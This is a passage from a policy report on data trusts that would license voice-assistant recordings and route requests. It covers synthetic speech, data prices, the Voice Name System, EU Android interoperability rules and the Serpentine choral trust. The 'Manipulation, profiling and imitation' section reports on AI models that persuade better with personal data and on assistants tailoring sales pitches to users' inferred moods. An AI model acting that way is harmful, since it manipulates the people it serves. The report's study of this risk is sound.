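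These results depended on adding the echoes of real rooms to the synthetic speech, which made the voices sound worse to listeners but more like phone calls. After a further change to the recogniser, a quarter of the real speech plus synthetic speech was enough to match the result with all the real speech.

However, the synthetic voices read transcripts of those same calls, so the researchers still needed the customers' words. Apple and Google train on some transcripts by default, so users who strike by withholding only their recordings leave the companies with the text they need to produce synthetic substitutes.

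### Speech that is harder to replace

Synthetic speech works less well for children. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues cloned the voices of 80 children from clips of about four seconds each and generated 16,000 recordings. They trained a small version of Whisper on these recordings, then tested it on other children telling stories. Its error rate fell from 19.8% to 16.4%. Training on 9.5 hours of real stories from 116 children instead lowered it to 8.8%.

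The synthetic recordings provided only about 30% of the improvement that the real ones did, and adding them to the real ones brought no further benefit. When the cloned voices read sentences from science lessons instead of stories, the error rate rose to 24.5%, which was higher than with no extra training. Even training on 168 hours of real children talking in science lessons lowered the error rate only to 17.7%.

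Recordings of the right kind were thus much more useful than a large quantity of the wrong kind. That supports the companies' claim that they need real household requests, which differ from podcasts in wording and sound. But recordings from 116 children were enough to make a large difference, and a developer could recruit that many families without dealing with a trust. Older people's speech and rare accents may be similarly hard to synthesise, though the results for children don't show that.

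Developers also need real speech to test their models. The model that Goodarzi and colleagues trained on synthetic stories got 2.1% of words wrong on other synthetic stories, but 16.4% on real ones. *Synthetic Twins* (2026), a study of Turkish speech recognition, cites earlier findings that between 21% and 34% of the failures found in tests with synthetic speech don't occur with human speech. But a test set can be small, so a developer could buy one fairly cheaply.

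Users' corrections may be the hardest data to replace. They show Amazon which words Alexa misheard and what the customer said, and YouTube videos contain nothing similar. Customers will keep correcting Alexa because they want the right answer, so an intermediary would have to stop Amazon from training on the corrections, and would again need a way to check that Amazon had complied.

### What speech costs

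The price of buying recordings elsewhere limits what an intermediary can charge. Prices for household speech are hard to find, but prices for similar material give a rough idea. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas surveyed deals up to October 2025 and report that developers paid $1 to $4 per minute of video, or $60 to $240 per hour. If the Gates Foundation's grant to African Next Voices covered the project's whole cost, each hour of speech cost roughly $244.

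At $60 to $240 an hour, 1,000 hours would cost $60,000 to $240,000. A large developer could easily afford that, so a trust offering ordinary English speech would struggle to charge much more. The trust could charge more if its recordings came with accurate transcripts or featured speakers the developer couldn't easily find.

Most of the money in this market goes to organisations that already control the material. In 17 of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list, the material's creators received nothing. Journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* were an exception, as their union secured them a quarter of the revenue. But unlike individual Alexa users, they produce work that their employer depends on.

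### Giving recordings to a competitor

An intermediary may achieve more by supplying data to a small developer than by withholding it from a large one. In *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) simulated a large company with everyone's data and a competitor with very little. They tested film ratings, Pinterest recommendations, image recognition and the detection of abusive comments. If 20% of users gave their data to the competitor, it achieved at least 80% of the improvement that the large company got from having all the data.

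Asking the same users to delete their data from the large company added little. With 30% of users taking part, deletion narrowed the gap between the two companies by at most another 5 percentage points. This is because, as in the speech formula, the first hours of data bring large improvements, so losing some data has little effect on a company that already has plenty.

Speech recognition wasn't among the four tasks, and a real competitor could download Whisper instead of starting from nothing. But the Kinyarwanda results suggest that a small contribution can greatly improve such a model when it handles a language badly. Fifty hours of speech is only half an hour from each of 100 people. A similar effort might help a small company serve an accent that Amazon had neglected, if somebody checked the transcripts.

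Giving voice data to a competitor puts pressure on Amazon only if customers then switch. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that a company with better technology may still fail because it lacks money or because changing services is too much trouble. An Echo owner can't simply install another company's speech recogniser on her speaker, even if it is more accurate.

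## Can an intermediary decide which models users meet?

An Echo owner who gives her recordings to a smaller company still has to talk to Alexa, because Amazon decides where a request goes after the wake word. Subirana and Levinson's white paper describes an alternative, the MIT Voice Name System (VNS), a public directory through which any device could pass a spoken request to any company's assistant. The paper also suggests that organisations acting for users could decide which AI models those users deal with.

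### A directory of spoken names

The VNS is modeled on the internet's domain name system. When someone types a web address, the browser uses a series of servers to find the numerical address of the computer that holds the site. In the VNS, people would say a name instead of typing one.

Suppose someone says "Hello Greenfield, buy apples" to reach a grocer called Greenfield. The device turns the speech into text, or has a server do it. A root server then directs the device to a server for English, which directs it to a server for requests that begin with "Hello". That server directs it to the grocer's own server, which handles the order. The device can store that server's address for next time. A user could also say "please switch to Alexander" to change assistants mid-conversation, much as people move between websites.

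Companies and individuals would buy names country by country. Subirana and Levinson suggested that GS1, the organisation behind retail barcodes, could run the root server.

They call their main principle "wake neutrality". Anyone could reserve a wake word, and devices would respond to it regardless of who made them. A grocer could choose its assistant's name, voice and personality without Amazon's permission, and nobody else would accidentally listen to its customers. No one could discriminate against a service because of its user, content or owner.

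A neutral directory connects people to whatever they ask for, but an intermediary that limits exposure has to refuse some connections. The two are compatible if the refusal comes from an organisation the user has chosen. The internet already works this way for families who use a domain name service that doesn't look up pornographic sites. The sites keep their addresses, and other people can still reach them.

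The proposal's spoken "ownership" command fits less well with neutrality. It would let a company take over a device's settings and make the company's address the default for all requests. This would be convenient for a shop setting up 50 devices in its aisles, but it would give a company that used it on a device in someone's kitchen the kind of control that Amazon has now.

### A filter for emotion

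Subirana and Levinson also proposed a "conversational privacy firewall" to stop people from revealing more than they intend. In their example, a baseball fan says he desperately needs two tickets for Sunday's Red Sox game and would pay any amount. The basic version converts this to text, so the seller doesn't hear his voice, accent or mood. A stronger version also removes any mention of his desperation and unlimited budget, so the seller receives only a search for two tickets to Sunday's game. If someone mentions a threat to their safety, the filter might leave the urgency in.

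They argue that nobody could reconstruct the original request, because each step discards information. The seller couldn't, but the filtering software still receives the full request. The filter therefore protects the fan only if he can trust whoever runs it. It would also remove the tone of voice that some newer assistants rely on.

### What the researchers built

Subirana and Levinson got a small part of this working. They sent recordings from several web browsers and from iPhone and Android apps to a server, which transcribed the speech, checked for a wake word and passed the command on. Test users could make shopping lists and review flash cards. In the laboratory, a light turned on and off when somebody said "on" or "off".

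The researchers also trained a model to judge whether two clips contained the same word. A company could then register a new name without anyone retraining the model. The model was right slightly less than 95% of the time on spoken digits from zero to nine, which would be far too inaccurate for a large directory. If it wrongly matched 5% of pairs of different words, comparing a spoken name with 1,000 registered names would produce about 50 false matches. It was also unreliable when nobody had said a wake word, and the researchers had no recordings in other languages or accents to test it on.

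The worldwide directory was only a proposal, and the root server and the language for removing emotion from requests were still in development. Subirana and Levinson give only a few sentences to the organisations that would govern exposure. These organisations would manage users' rights according to each user's preferences, which might include the voice that speaks to them and, one day, the goals of a language learner. Subirana and Levinson don't explain who would run the organisations, what duties they would owe, or what should happen when a user wants something the organisation considers harmful.

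### Ways to limit exposure

A data trust could fill some of those gaps by keeping a list of approved assistants. Suppose the Irish trust for speaker owners runs its own router, and one member has told the trust that she doesn't want assistants to analyse her mood or speak in a copy of a real person's voice. She asks Willow, an invented cooking assistant, to plan a week of cheap dinners.

Her speaker transcribes the request and sends the text to the trust's router, which finds Willow's address in the directory. Before forwarding anything, the router checks the trust's list and her preferences. Willow is on the list, but it estimates customers' moods when it receives audio, so the router sends only the text. The reply is also text, and the speaker reads it aloud in a voice she has chosen. If Willow weren't on the list, the speaker would explain why and suggest another assistant, or let her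 continue anyway.

The main weakness is that the router checks only an address, which doesn't identify the model behind it. Amazon has said that Alexa+ uses different models for different tasks, including its own Nova and Anthropic's Claude. Willow could likewise change its supplier at any time. The trust would need a contract requiring Willow to announce such changes, and the trust could send regular test requests to look for unannounced ones.

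Choosing a default assistant is much simpler and needs no new directory. The member, or the trust on her advice, picks the assistant that receives any request in which she doesn't name one. This limits her exposure only a little, because the default assistant may still pass her request to other companies.

Under certification, an independent body tests assistants against published standards and gives a mark to those that pass. The mark can help people who haven't joined any intermediary, if they notice it. A certificate applies only to the version the body tested, so frequent updates are a problem here too.

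A trust can also license its recordings on conditions, such as allowing a developer to train a speech model only if nobody uses the finished model to infer emotions or imitate members. The licence for BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, is a precedent. It forbids certain harmful uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to keep those restrictions. Such terms protect everyone who encounters the model, including people outside the trust, but they do not cover models trained on other people's speech. As with any limit on training, breaches would also be hard to prove.

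### Voluntary cooperation between assistants

Every arrangement that depends on a router or a default needs the device maker's cooperation. Amazon offered some in September 2019, when it launched the Voice Interoperability Initiative with more than 30 other companies, including Microsoft, Sonos and Spotify. The members wanted several assistants to work on one device, each with its own wake word. Apple, Google and Samsung weren't among the founding members. In 2023 the audio company Harman released JBL speakers that could listen for both Alexa and Google Assistant, so the idea is technically feasible. But the initiative let manufacturers decide which assistants their devices would carry and gave Echo owners no right to add one.

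The Open Voice Network, which grew partly out of Subirana's laboratory, began in June 2020 as a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. It worked on shared standards and on making voice technology more trustworthy. *More Trust, Less Eavesdropping in Conversational AI* (Anderson, 2022) describes some of the ideas it explored. A user could enter a "training mode" in which the assistant asked for permission to train on what she said, and the company might delete the data afterwards. The assistant could also offer to read out a company's privacy policy.

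The network later became the Open Voice Interoperability Initiative, also within the Linux Foundation. It has published message formats that let one assistant hand a conversation to another, which is close to what the VNS was for. A trust could build a router on these formats, but the router could reach Alexa or Siri only if Amazon or Apple adopted them.

### Choice of assistant on phones

Phone owners have more choice than smart speaker owners. Android has long let people change the assistant that opens when they hold down a button. Since December 2025, a Japanese competition law has let iPhone owners in Japan open a rival voice assistant with the side button. Opening an assistant by voice alone is harder, because the phone has to listen for the wake word while its screen is off.

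The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give competitors the same access to phone features as their own services get. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission set out what this means for AI assistants on Android, which about 60% of Europe's mobile users have. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must open 11 features free of charge, including wake-word detection. It has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. An Android user could then call ChatGPT by voice as easily as Gemini, an example from *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026).

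The measures are legally binding, although proceedings of this kind can't themselves lead to a fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google has appealed to the EU's General Court, arguing that the order would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks. The order stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it.

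Google's security concern is reasonable, because an assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could do far more damage than one that only answers questions. The Commission partly accepted this concern and allowed Google to restrict five of the features, including automating tasks in other apps, to assistants that pass certification. Users must also consent before an assistant gets access to any feature.

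The DMA was meant to give Europeans more assistants to choose from, but Apple responded by delaying one of its own. In June 2026, it announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with iOS 27, and blamed regulators for rejecting its proposals to support rival assistants safely. Apple gave no date for a later release (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*).

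The Android order could help a data trust, even though the Commission wrote it for companies that compete with Gemini. Wake-word detection isn't one of the five restricted features, so the trust should be able to offer its router as an assistant with its own wake word. Qualifying for the restricted features would be harder, because Google may require an assistant to have "advanced reasoning capabilities", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), and a router that only forwards requests has none. The Commission does promise a separate process for services that aren't AI. The order covers only Android mobile devices, so it doesn't help members who use Echo speakers at home.

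### Manipulation, profiling and imitation

The best reason to let an intermediary limit which models users meet is that users can't easily tell what an assistant is doing to them. A user can hear that an answer is wrong or rude, but not that the assistant has inferred her mood and changed its sales pitch to suit it.

Personal information can make AI more persuasive. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. This supports letting an intermediary filter which models users meet, because a voice can reveal some of the same information. But the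 debates were in writing and the model is now old. Newer models might be just as persuasive without personal information.

The law covers some of these dangers. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that cause significant harm. With a few exceptions, it also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, but not at home. An intermediary could refuse emotion recognition at home for members who dislike it, while other people continued to use assistants that respond to their mood.

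In 2022 Amazon demonstrated a version of Alexa that read a child a story in his dead grandmother's voice, which it could copy from less than a minute of speech. Some families would treasure this and others would find it horrible. A router could block cloned voices for families who don't want them, or allow them only if the person imitated had agreed. It couldn't stop someone from playing a clone on a device it doesn't control.

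An intermediary could also strengthen competition between assistants. Most people will probably keep the assistant that came with their phone, but a trust could compare the alternatives and change the default for members who agreed.

### The middleware precedent

Social media provides the closest comparison. In *How to Save Democracy from Technology* (2021), Francis Fukuyama, Barak Richman and Ashish Goel proposed that platforms such as Facebook let independent companies filter and rank what users see. They called these companies' software "middleware". Facebook would keep the posts and accounts, but a user could choose, for example, a newspaper or a university to decide what appeared at the top of her feed.

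In *Making Middleware Work* (2021), Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, liked the idea but pointed out several unsolved problems. She asked whether outside providers could process so much data quickly enough and how they would make money. Many providers would each have to pay people to judge the same posts. A provider would also need to read posts from the user's friends, who hadn't agreed to this.

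The amount of data is a smaller problem for voice assistants, since a router handles one request at a time. Trusts would still duplicate work, because each would have to test the same assistants and retest them after every update. The problem of the friends in Keller's example would also arise with guests in a member's kitchen, whose words would pass through a router they had never heard of.

Nathalie Maréchal, who studies technology policy, objected in *Fixing the Business Model* (2021) that middleware would leave in place the real problem with social media, which was targeted advertising. A router likewise can send a member to an assistant without advertising, if one exists, but it can't change how other assistants make money.

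The social network Bluesky has since put much of the idea into practice. Its users can choose feeds designed by other people and, since 2024, subscribe to independent moderation services that label posts. Users decide whether to hide labelled posts, see a warning or ignore the label. An intermediary for voice could similarly tell members that an assistant analyses emotions and let them decide whether to continue. Unlike Bluesky's network, however, Amazon's Alexa was not built to allow this.

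### Paternalism and narrower information

The trustees might block a companion chatbot because they think it encourages lonely people to depend on it. A member who enjoys talking to it every evening could fairly object that she joined to control her data, not to let the trustees decide which chatbots she can talk to.

The objection is much weaker if the trust only applies preferences that members have set themselves. But members won't want to answer a question about every assistant, so the trust would have to guess the rest of their preferences. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested how well software can make similar guesses. They asked 205 people which personal data an AI agent could share in various situations, then trained a system to predict their answers. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time, or 66.9% without data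 on the person's earlier choices. High-confidence predictions were more accurate.

Choosing an assistant is a different decision from sharing data, so the figures may not apply. Even at 85% accuracy, a router would go against the member's wishes about 15 times in 100. Participants in the study also made mistakes, often allowing more or less than was appropriate. A sensible router would act alone when its confidence was high, ask the member when it wasn't, and let the member overrule it with a sentence. This wouldn't protect someone whom a chatbot had already persuaded to overrule the router. For adults, that risk is probably worth accepting, because the alternative gives trustees a veto over which chatbots members may talk to.

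Limiting which models users meet can also narrow what they learn. A trust run by a church or a political party might approve only assistants that share its views. Critics of middleware worry that people would choose filters that confirm what they already believe, and the danger may be greater with voice. Someone scrolling through a feed sees dozens of posts and may notice that something is missing, but an assistant usually reads out one answer. A member who asks for a blocked assistant by name will at least notice the block, but if she names none, she can't see how the router chose unless the trust publishes its list of approved assistants and its reasons.

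### Liability for approval

A trust that approves assistants may be liable for harm they cause. After a French company filled breast implants with industrial silicone, women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had certified the company's quality controls, and in 2021 a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. Similarly, if an approved assistant gave a member dangerous medical advice, she could argue that the trust should have tested it better. One serious claim could ruin a trust that spends €400,000 a year in total.

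The trust could reduce the risk by promising less, for example by stating that it had checked only how an assistant handles recordings and had not tested its medical advice. But members may reasonably take "approved" to mean "safe", and a list with too many warnings would not be much use to them.

Developers could also sue over being blocked. US law protects companies that supply filtering tools from many such claims. But in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a federal appeals court held that this protection doesn't cover blocking a competitor's product to gain an advantage. A trust with its own assistant would therefore have to be especially careful about rejecting others.

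### The power of the router

Whoever controls the router becomes a gatekeeper. Google's certification programme for Android shows how easily this can happen, even under a law intended to reduce gatekeepers' power. Wolters Kluwer points out that Google, or a body it approves, will decide which rivals qualify for the features that matter most to them. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. The Commission had insisted in an earlier decision about Apple that a gatekeeper could not have discretion over who benefits from access.

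A trust would face less obvious temptations. Companies pay large sums to be the default option. In 2022, for example, Google paid Apple about $20 billion, largely to remain the default search engine on Apple's devices. If a trust's recommendation moved thousands of customers, assistant companies would offer to pay for it. Even if the trustees kept none of the money, the trust could come to depend on that income.

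Control over which models its members meet would, however, give the trust bargaining power that recordings alone don't. In Vincent and colleagues' simulations, users who left a service did far more damage than those who only withheld their data. A router would make leaving easy, because the trust could send its members' requests to a competitor while they kept their speakers. A small developer might accept strict limits on training in return for 50,000 customers.

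A trust that did both jobs, as Subirana and Levinson proposed, would have a conflict of interest. It would license recordings to a developer and also judge that developer's assistant, and an unfavourable judgement could lose it the licence fee. Separate organisations would avoid this conflict, but the trust would have a weaker bargaining position and each user would have to join two organisations.

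## Would people join, and could an intermediary pay its way?

A trust that licenses recordings or routes requests needs members and has to pay its staff. Most of the evidence on whether people would join comes from surveys, but 15 British choirs have taken part in a trial of an intermediary for voice recordings.

### The Choral Data Trust Experiment

The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst wrote a songbook for training AI, then travelled around the UK to record community choirs singing it. They worked with the French music research institute IRCAM and engineers from Stability AI to train singing models for *The Call*, an exhibition that opened at the London gallery Serpentine in autumn 2024.

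Serpentine also set up an intermediary to give the singers a say in how others used the recordings. Its team consisted of curators, lawyers and an independent "data steward", Jennifer Ding, who dealt with the choirs. She explained the training process to singers in video calls and then surveyed their preferences, as Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2024) describe in *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*.

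Only 4% of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for the exhibition, but more than 25% were uncomfortable with people outside the project training one. With a single opt-out, respondents couldn't allow one and refuse the other. Over 92% wanted future users to credit their choir, while 34% wanted credit for themselves. The number of respondents is unclear. Ding and colleagues report "over 100 responses from each of the 15 choirs", which would be at least 1,500, but they also mention "hundreds of choristers". The total may have been just over 100.

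Thirty-seven of the singers then cast more than 700 votes on possible licence terms through Polis, an online tool that groups people who vote alike. Two of the three groups opposed public sharing and commercial use, while the third was more relaxed about both. About 90% of voters, or roughly 33 people, agreed to share the recordings with anyone who followed the licence. The voters were few and had volunteered, so the vote is weak evidence of what all the singers wanted.

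The lawyers turned these preferences into two agreements. One sets terms for use, security, credit and payment, based on performers' rights in recordings of their work. The other lets soloists, whose individual voices are identifiable, ask the intermediary to exercise their data protection rights. Only the second would help Alexa users, since asking for a timer isn't a performance. Despite the project's name, the intermediary is a company acting under contracts, and the title of Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) has "Trust" in quotation marks.

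The vote had pointed to a standard Creative Commons licence, under which anyone could have passed the recordings on for non-commercial purposes. Serpentine (2025) adopted a stricter licence. Users can train models for non-commercial purposes, but they can't share the recordings or extract a soloist's voice. When the licence ends, they must delete their copies of the recordings, but they don't have to delete the models. If they publish a model, it must be under irrevocable Creative Commons terms, so a singer who changed her mind couldn't withdraw it.

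The dataset has had little use so far. According to an undated copy of Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset*, people who share their contact details can download a compressed preview, but neither complete version is available. The preview had been downloaded 21 times in the previous month. The published licence leaves the address of its code of conduct blank. Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, the project's own summary, lists shared decision-making and legal constraints as particular challenges.

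The trial shows that an intermediary can find out what contributors want and write much of it into a licence. But these singers had met the artists and agreed to record for a known purpose, and they already belonged to groups that met regularly. Smart speaker owners don't know one another, and their recordings are a by-product of asking the device to do something.

### Surveys in Germany and the United States

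In *Balancing Privacy and Data Utilization*, Lassak, Püschel and colleagues (2025) surveyed a broader sample of 714 people in Germany and 1,036 in the United States. Participants read about an invented service called Dawi, which would handle their medical, car, online or smart-device data and give other organisations access to it. The researchers randomly varied details such as who ran Dawi and who received the data. Participants rated how likely they would be to use Dawi on a scale from 1 to 7.

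The average was 3.1 in Germany and 3.8 in the United States, and about 30% of participants rejected the idea outright. Smart-device data, the category closest to voice recordings, did worst in Germany, where 41% gave it the lowest possible rating and only 12% chose 6 or 7. In the United States, 26% gave it the lowest rating and 23% chose 6 or 7.

Germans were more willing to use Dawi for smart-device data if the data contained nothing personal. A voice trust can't easily promise that, because a voice can identify the speaker. When asked directly, 70% of Germans said that sending data to outside recipients would make them less willing to use it, and 67% said the same about giving businesses access. Among Americans, the figures were 52% and 42%. A trust that sent recordings to a commercial developer would be doing both. Letting the developer use the data only on the trust's own computers might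 help a little, since 46% of Germans and 29% of Americans objected to access on those terms.

Payment made people more willing to share medical data in both countries, and car data in Germany, but had no clear effect on their willingness to share smart-device data. The €12 a year in the Irish example might therefore attract few members. A few participants mentioned better speech recognition in voice assistants as another possible benefit.

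Participants said they cared who ran the service, where it stored data and who supervised it, but varying these details had no measurable effect on their ratings. This suggests that good governance may not persuade people to join. However, the study didn't test a fiduciary duty, and most participants had never heard of data trustees. They were also rating a hypothetical service. Fewer people would probably fill in the forms for a real one than the ratings suggest, since people rarely use the privacy settings they already have.

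### The record of working intermediaries

A May 2026 copy of the European Commission's register lists 33 data intermediation services in eight countries, and 22 of the services are in France or the Netherlands. While the law was being prepared, the Commission had allowed for as many as 150. Governments caused some of the delay, because by November 2025 six member states still hadn't told the Commission which authority would supervise intermediaries. Names such as Space Data Marketplace and Real Data 4 Real Estate suggest that several of the services connect businesses rather than serve households.

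Money is another obstacle. Intermediaries have almost consistently complained that they can't find a sound financial model without selling additional services, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). One mid-sized company said putting its data business in a separate legal entity, as the law requires, would cost more than €1 million.

The Digital Omnibus would remove that requirement, and the Commission's staff predict that this would bring in 21 to 36 more intermediaries. But they calculate the increase from a baseline of 150, more than four times the number on the register. The change also wouldn't save anything for a trust with no other business to separate. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament isn't expected to settle its position on the Omnibus until February 2027.

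The cooperative The Good Data closed after Google rejected its software and too few people joined. MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative founded in 2015, has lasted longer. Its members decide which research projects can use their data, and it doesn't pay them. One project gave people with pollen allergies an app for tracking their symptoms. Salus Coop in Barcelona also relies on members' wish to help medical research. Both have a purpose that people easily understand, but a cooperative that sells recordings of everyday requests to voice assistants would have to explain why people should join.

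The best-known plan for a data trust never got as far as seeking members. In October 2018 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a civic data trust for Quayside, a district it hoped to build on Toronto's waterfront. Sensors would collect data in streets and buildings, and the trust would decide who could collect and use it. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario who was advising Sidewalk, resigned that month because the proposal wouldn't have required other companies to remove identifying details as they collected data.

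A year later, Sidewalk and Waterfront Toronto, the public body responsible for the area, dropped the trust and agreed to rely on existing law and public oversight. Sidewalk abandoned the whole project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty. The trust had a basic weakness: the company that wanted the data had designed the body that would control access to it. People walking through Quayside also couldn't have chosen to join or leave the trust, and could have avoided it only by staying out of the area.

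### What a voice trust would cost

The European Commission estimates that running an intermediary has fixed costs of about €250,000 a year. That includes €150,000 for two and a half staff and €40,000 for computing and security, but nothing specifically for outside lawyers or auditors. Suppose a voice trust spends another €50,000 on those, plus €2 per member on identity checks, storage and support. With N members, its annual cost in euros is

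C = 300,000 + 2N.

For the 50,000 members in the Irish example, this again comes to €400,000. That estimate may be low, since a proposed European collection of digitised books would cost at least €500,000 a year to run, according to Data Stewards' *10 data commons for cultural knowledge and preservation*. A single lawsuit against Amazon could also use up the legal budget.

The table shows how many hours of speech the trust would have to license each year to cover its costs. It uses the rough price range of $60 to $240 an hour from deals for similar material and treats dollars and euros as equal.

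| Members | Annual cost | Cost per member | Hours to license at €240 | Hours to license at €60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | €310,000 | €62 | 1,292 | 5,167 |
| 50,000 | €400,000 | €8 | 1,667 | 6,667 |
| 500,000 | €1.3 million | €2.60 | 5,417 | 21,667 |

Members could supply that much. Someone who makes five three-second requests a day produces about an hour and a half of speech a year, so 50,000 members would produce some 76,000 hours. Finding buyers is harder. Each extra hour helps less than the last, so a developer has little reason to buy as much again next year, but the trust has to pay its staff every year. The €1 million offer in the earlier example was generous, since it would buy about 4,200 hours even at the highest price.

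Low recruitment would make the figures worse. If 600,000 people in Ireland own an Echo, and 12% of them are as keen as the Germans who chose 6 or 7 for smart-device data, the trust would have 72,000 likely members. If one in ten of those actually signed up, it would have 7,200 members and cost about €44 a year per member.

A trust for ordinary household speech therefore probably couldn't cover its costs from licence fees. A trust with scarcer recordings, such as children's speech, could charge more per hour of audio but would have fewer possible members.

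### Who pays, and what they might expect

Membership fees create the smallest conflict of interest, because the trustees depend on the people they serve. But €44 a year is a lot to pay for a service whose benefits are hard to see. Fees would also exclude people who can't afford them and give trustees a reason to exaggerate the dangers of voice assistants to keep members.

Grants let a trust start without charging anyone, but the funder may have its own aims. Serpentine commissioned the exhibition that needed the choirs' recordings and also ran the intermediary that represented the singers. If the singers had objected to the exhibition, the intermediary would have had to oppose the gallery that ran it. The singers had outside lawyers, which reduced the risk. The conflict would be more serious if Google funded a trust meant to negotiate with Google. Grants also run out, usually after a few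 years, but members' recordings still need protection afterwards.

A levy would provide steadier income. Many European countries already charge one on devices that can copy music or books, and pass the money to collecting societies, which represent artists and authors. If Irish shops sold 200,000 smart speakers a year, a €2 levy would raise the €400,000 that a trust with 50,000 members needs. But trustees would get this money whether or not they served members well, and would get more as more people bought speakers. Collecting societies have sometimes failed the people they represent. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court ruled that VG Wort, a society for writers and publishers, had no right to give publishers a fixed share of money that belonged to authors.

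Public funding avoids dependence on speaker sales but gives the government influence over a body that may need to refuse it access to recordings. A multi-year budget set by parliament would reduce that influence, although a later parliament could cut the budget.

The best arrangement may be to let each person choose which trust receives their share of a levy or public grant. Italian taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to a charity of their choice. If speaker owners could similarly assign their €2 to any approved trust, trustees would have to keep their members' confidence to keep their income, and nobody would have to pay a fee. Trusts might then spend too much on advertising, so the rules would need to cap that spending.

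### Whom the trustees would represent

Members of a voice trust would probably differ from other smart-speaker owners. In the surveys by Lassak and colleagues, older people and Germans with stronger privacy concerns were less willing to use a data trustee for smart-device data, while Americans with a background in information technology were more willing. A trust might therefore attract younger, more technical and less worried people, who would agree to looser terms than those who stayed away. Amazon could then cite its deal with the trust as evidence that users were content.

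Within the trust, the easiest way to handle disagreement is to let members decide individually. If the choirs' three groups had recorded separately, the relaxed group could have allowed commercial use while the others refused. Singers can't decide individually about a choir recording, because every voice is in it, but most requests to a smart speaker come from one person. As with the choice of assistants, the trust could infer most of a member's preferences from a few answers. Wu and colleagues found that their predictions improved by 10.8% when they knew how someone had handled one to four earlier requests.

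Members still have to decide some things together, such as whether to settle a lawsuit or accept a minimum price. An open vote could leave those decisions to a few enthusiasts, as with the 37 choristers. Ireland has used assemblies of randomly chosen citizens to consider constitutional questions, including abortion. A trust could similarly pay 50 members, chosen by lot, to spend a weekend studying a proposed licence. Those 50 would be more typical of the membership than volunteers would, though not of speaker owners in general.

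Decisions also affect people who join later. Shortly before *The Call* closed, the artists held a public recording session where participants could add their voices to the training data, according to Serpentine's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst*. By then, the choirs had given their views on the terms. *Revising research practices for singing data collection* (2026) describes a similar problem in singing datasets generally, where people contribute at a single event and so have limited power over later licensing. A trust could reduce this problem by granting short licences and consulting current members before each renewal.

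Copyright law offers a way to act for people who haven't joined. In the Nordic countries, a collecting society that represents enough authors can also license other authors' work, unless those authors opt out. A 2019 EU directive allows this elsewhere if the society is "sufficiently representative". Spain's government drafted such a scheme for AI training but withdrew it in January 2025 after artists objected.

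A voice trust would need new legislation to do the same, because consent under the GDPR is personal. It would also struggle to show that it was representative, because its 7,200 members would make up 1.2% of the 600,000 Echo owners.
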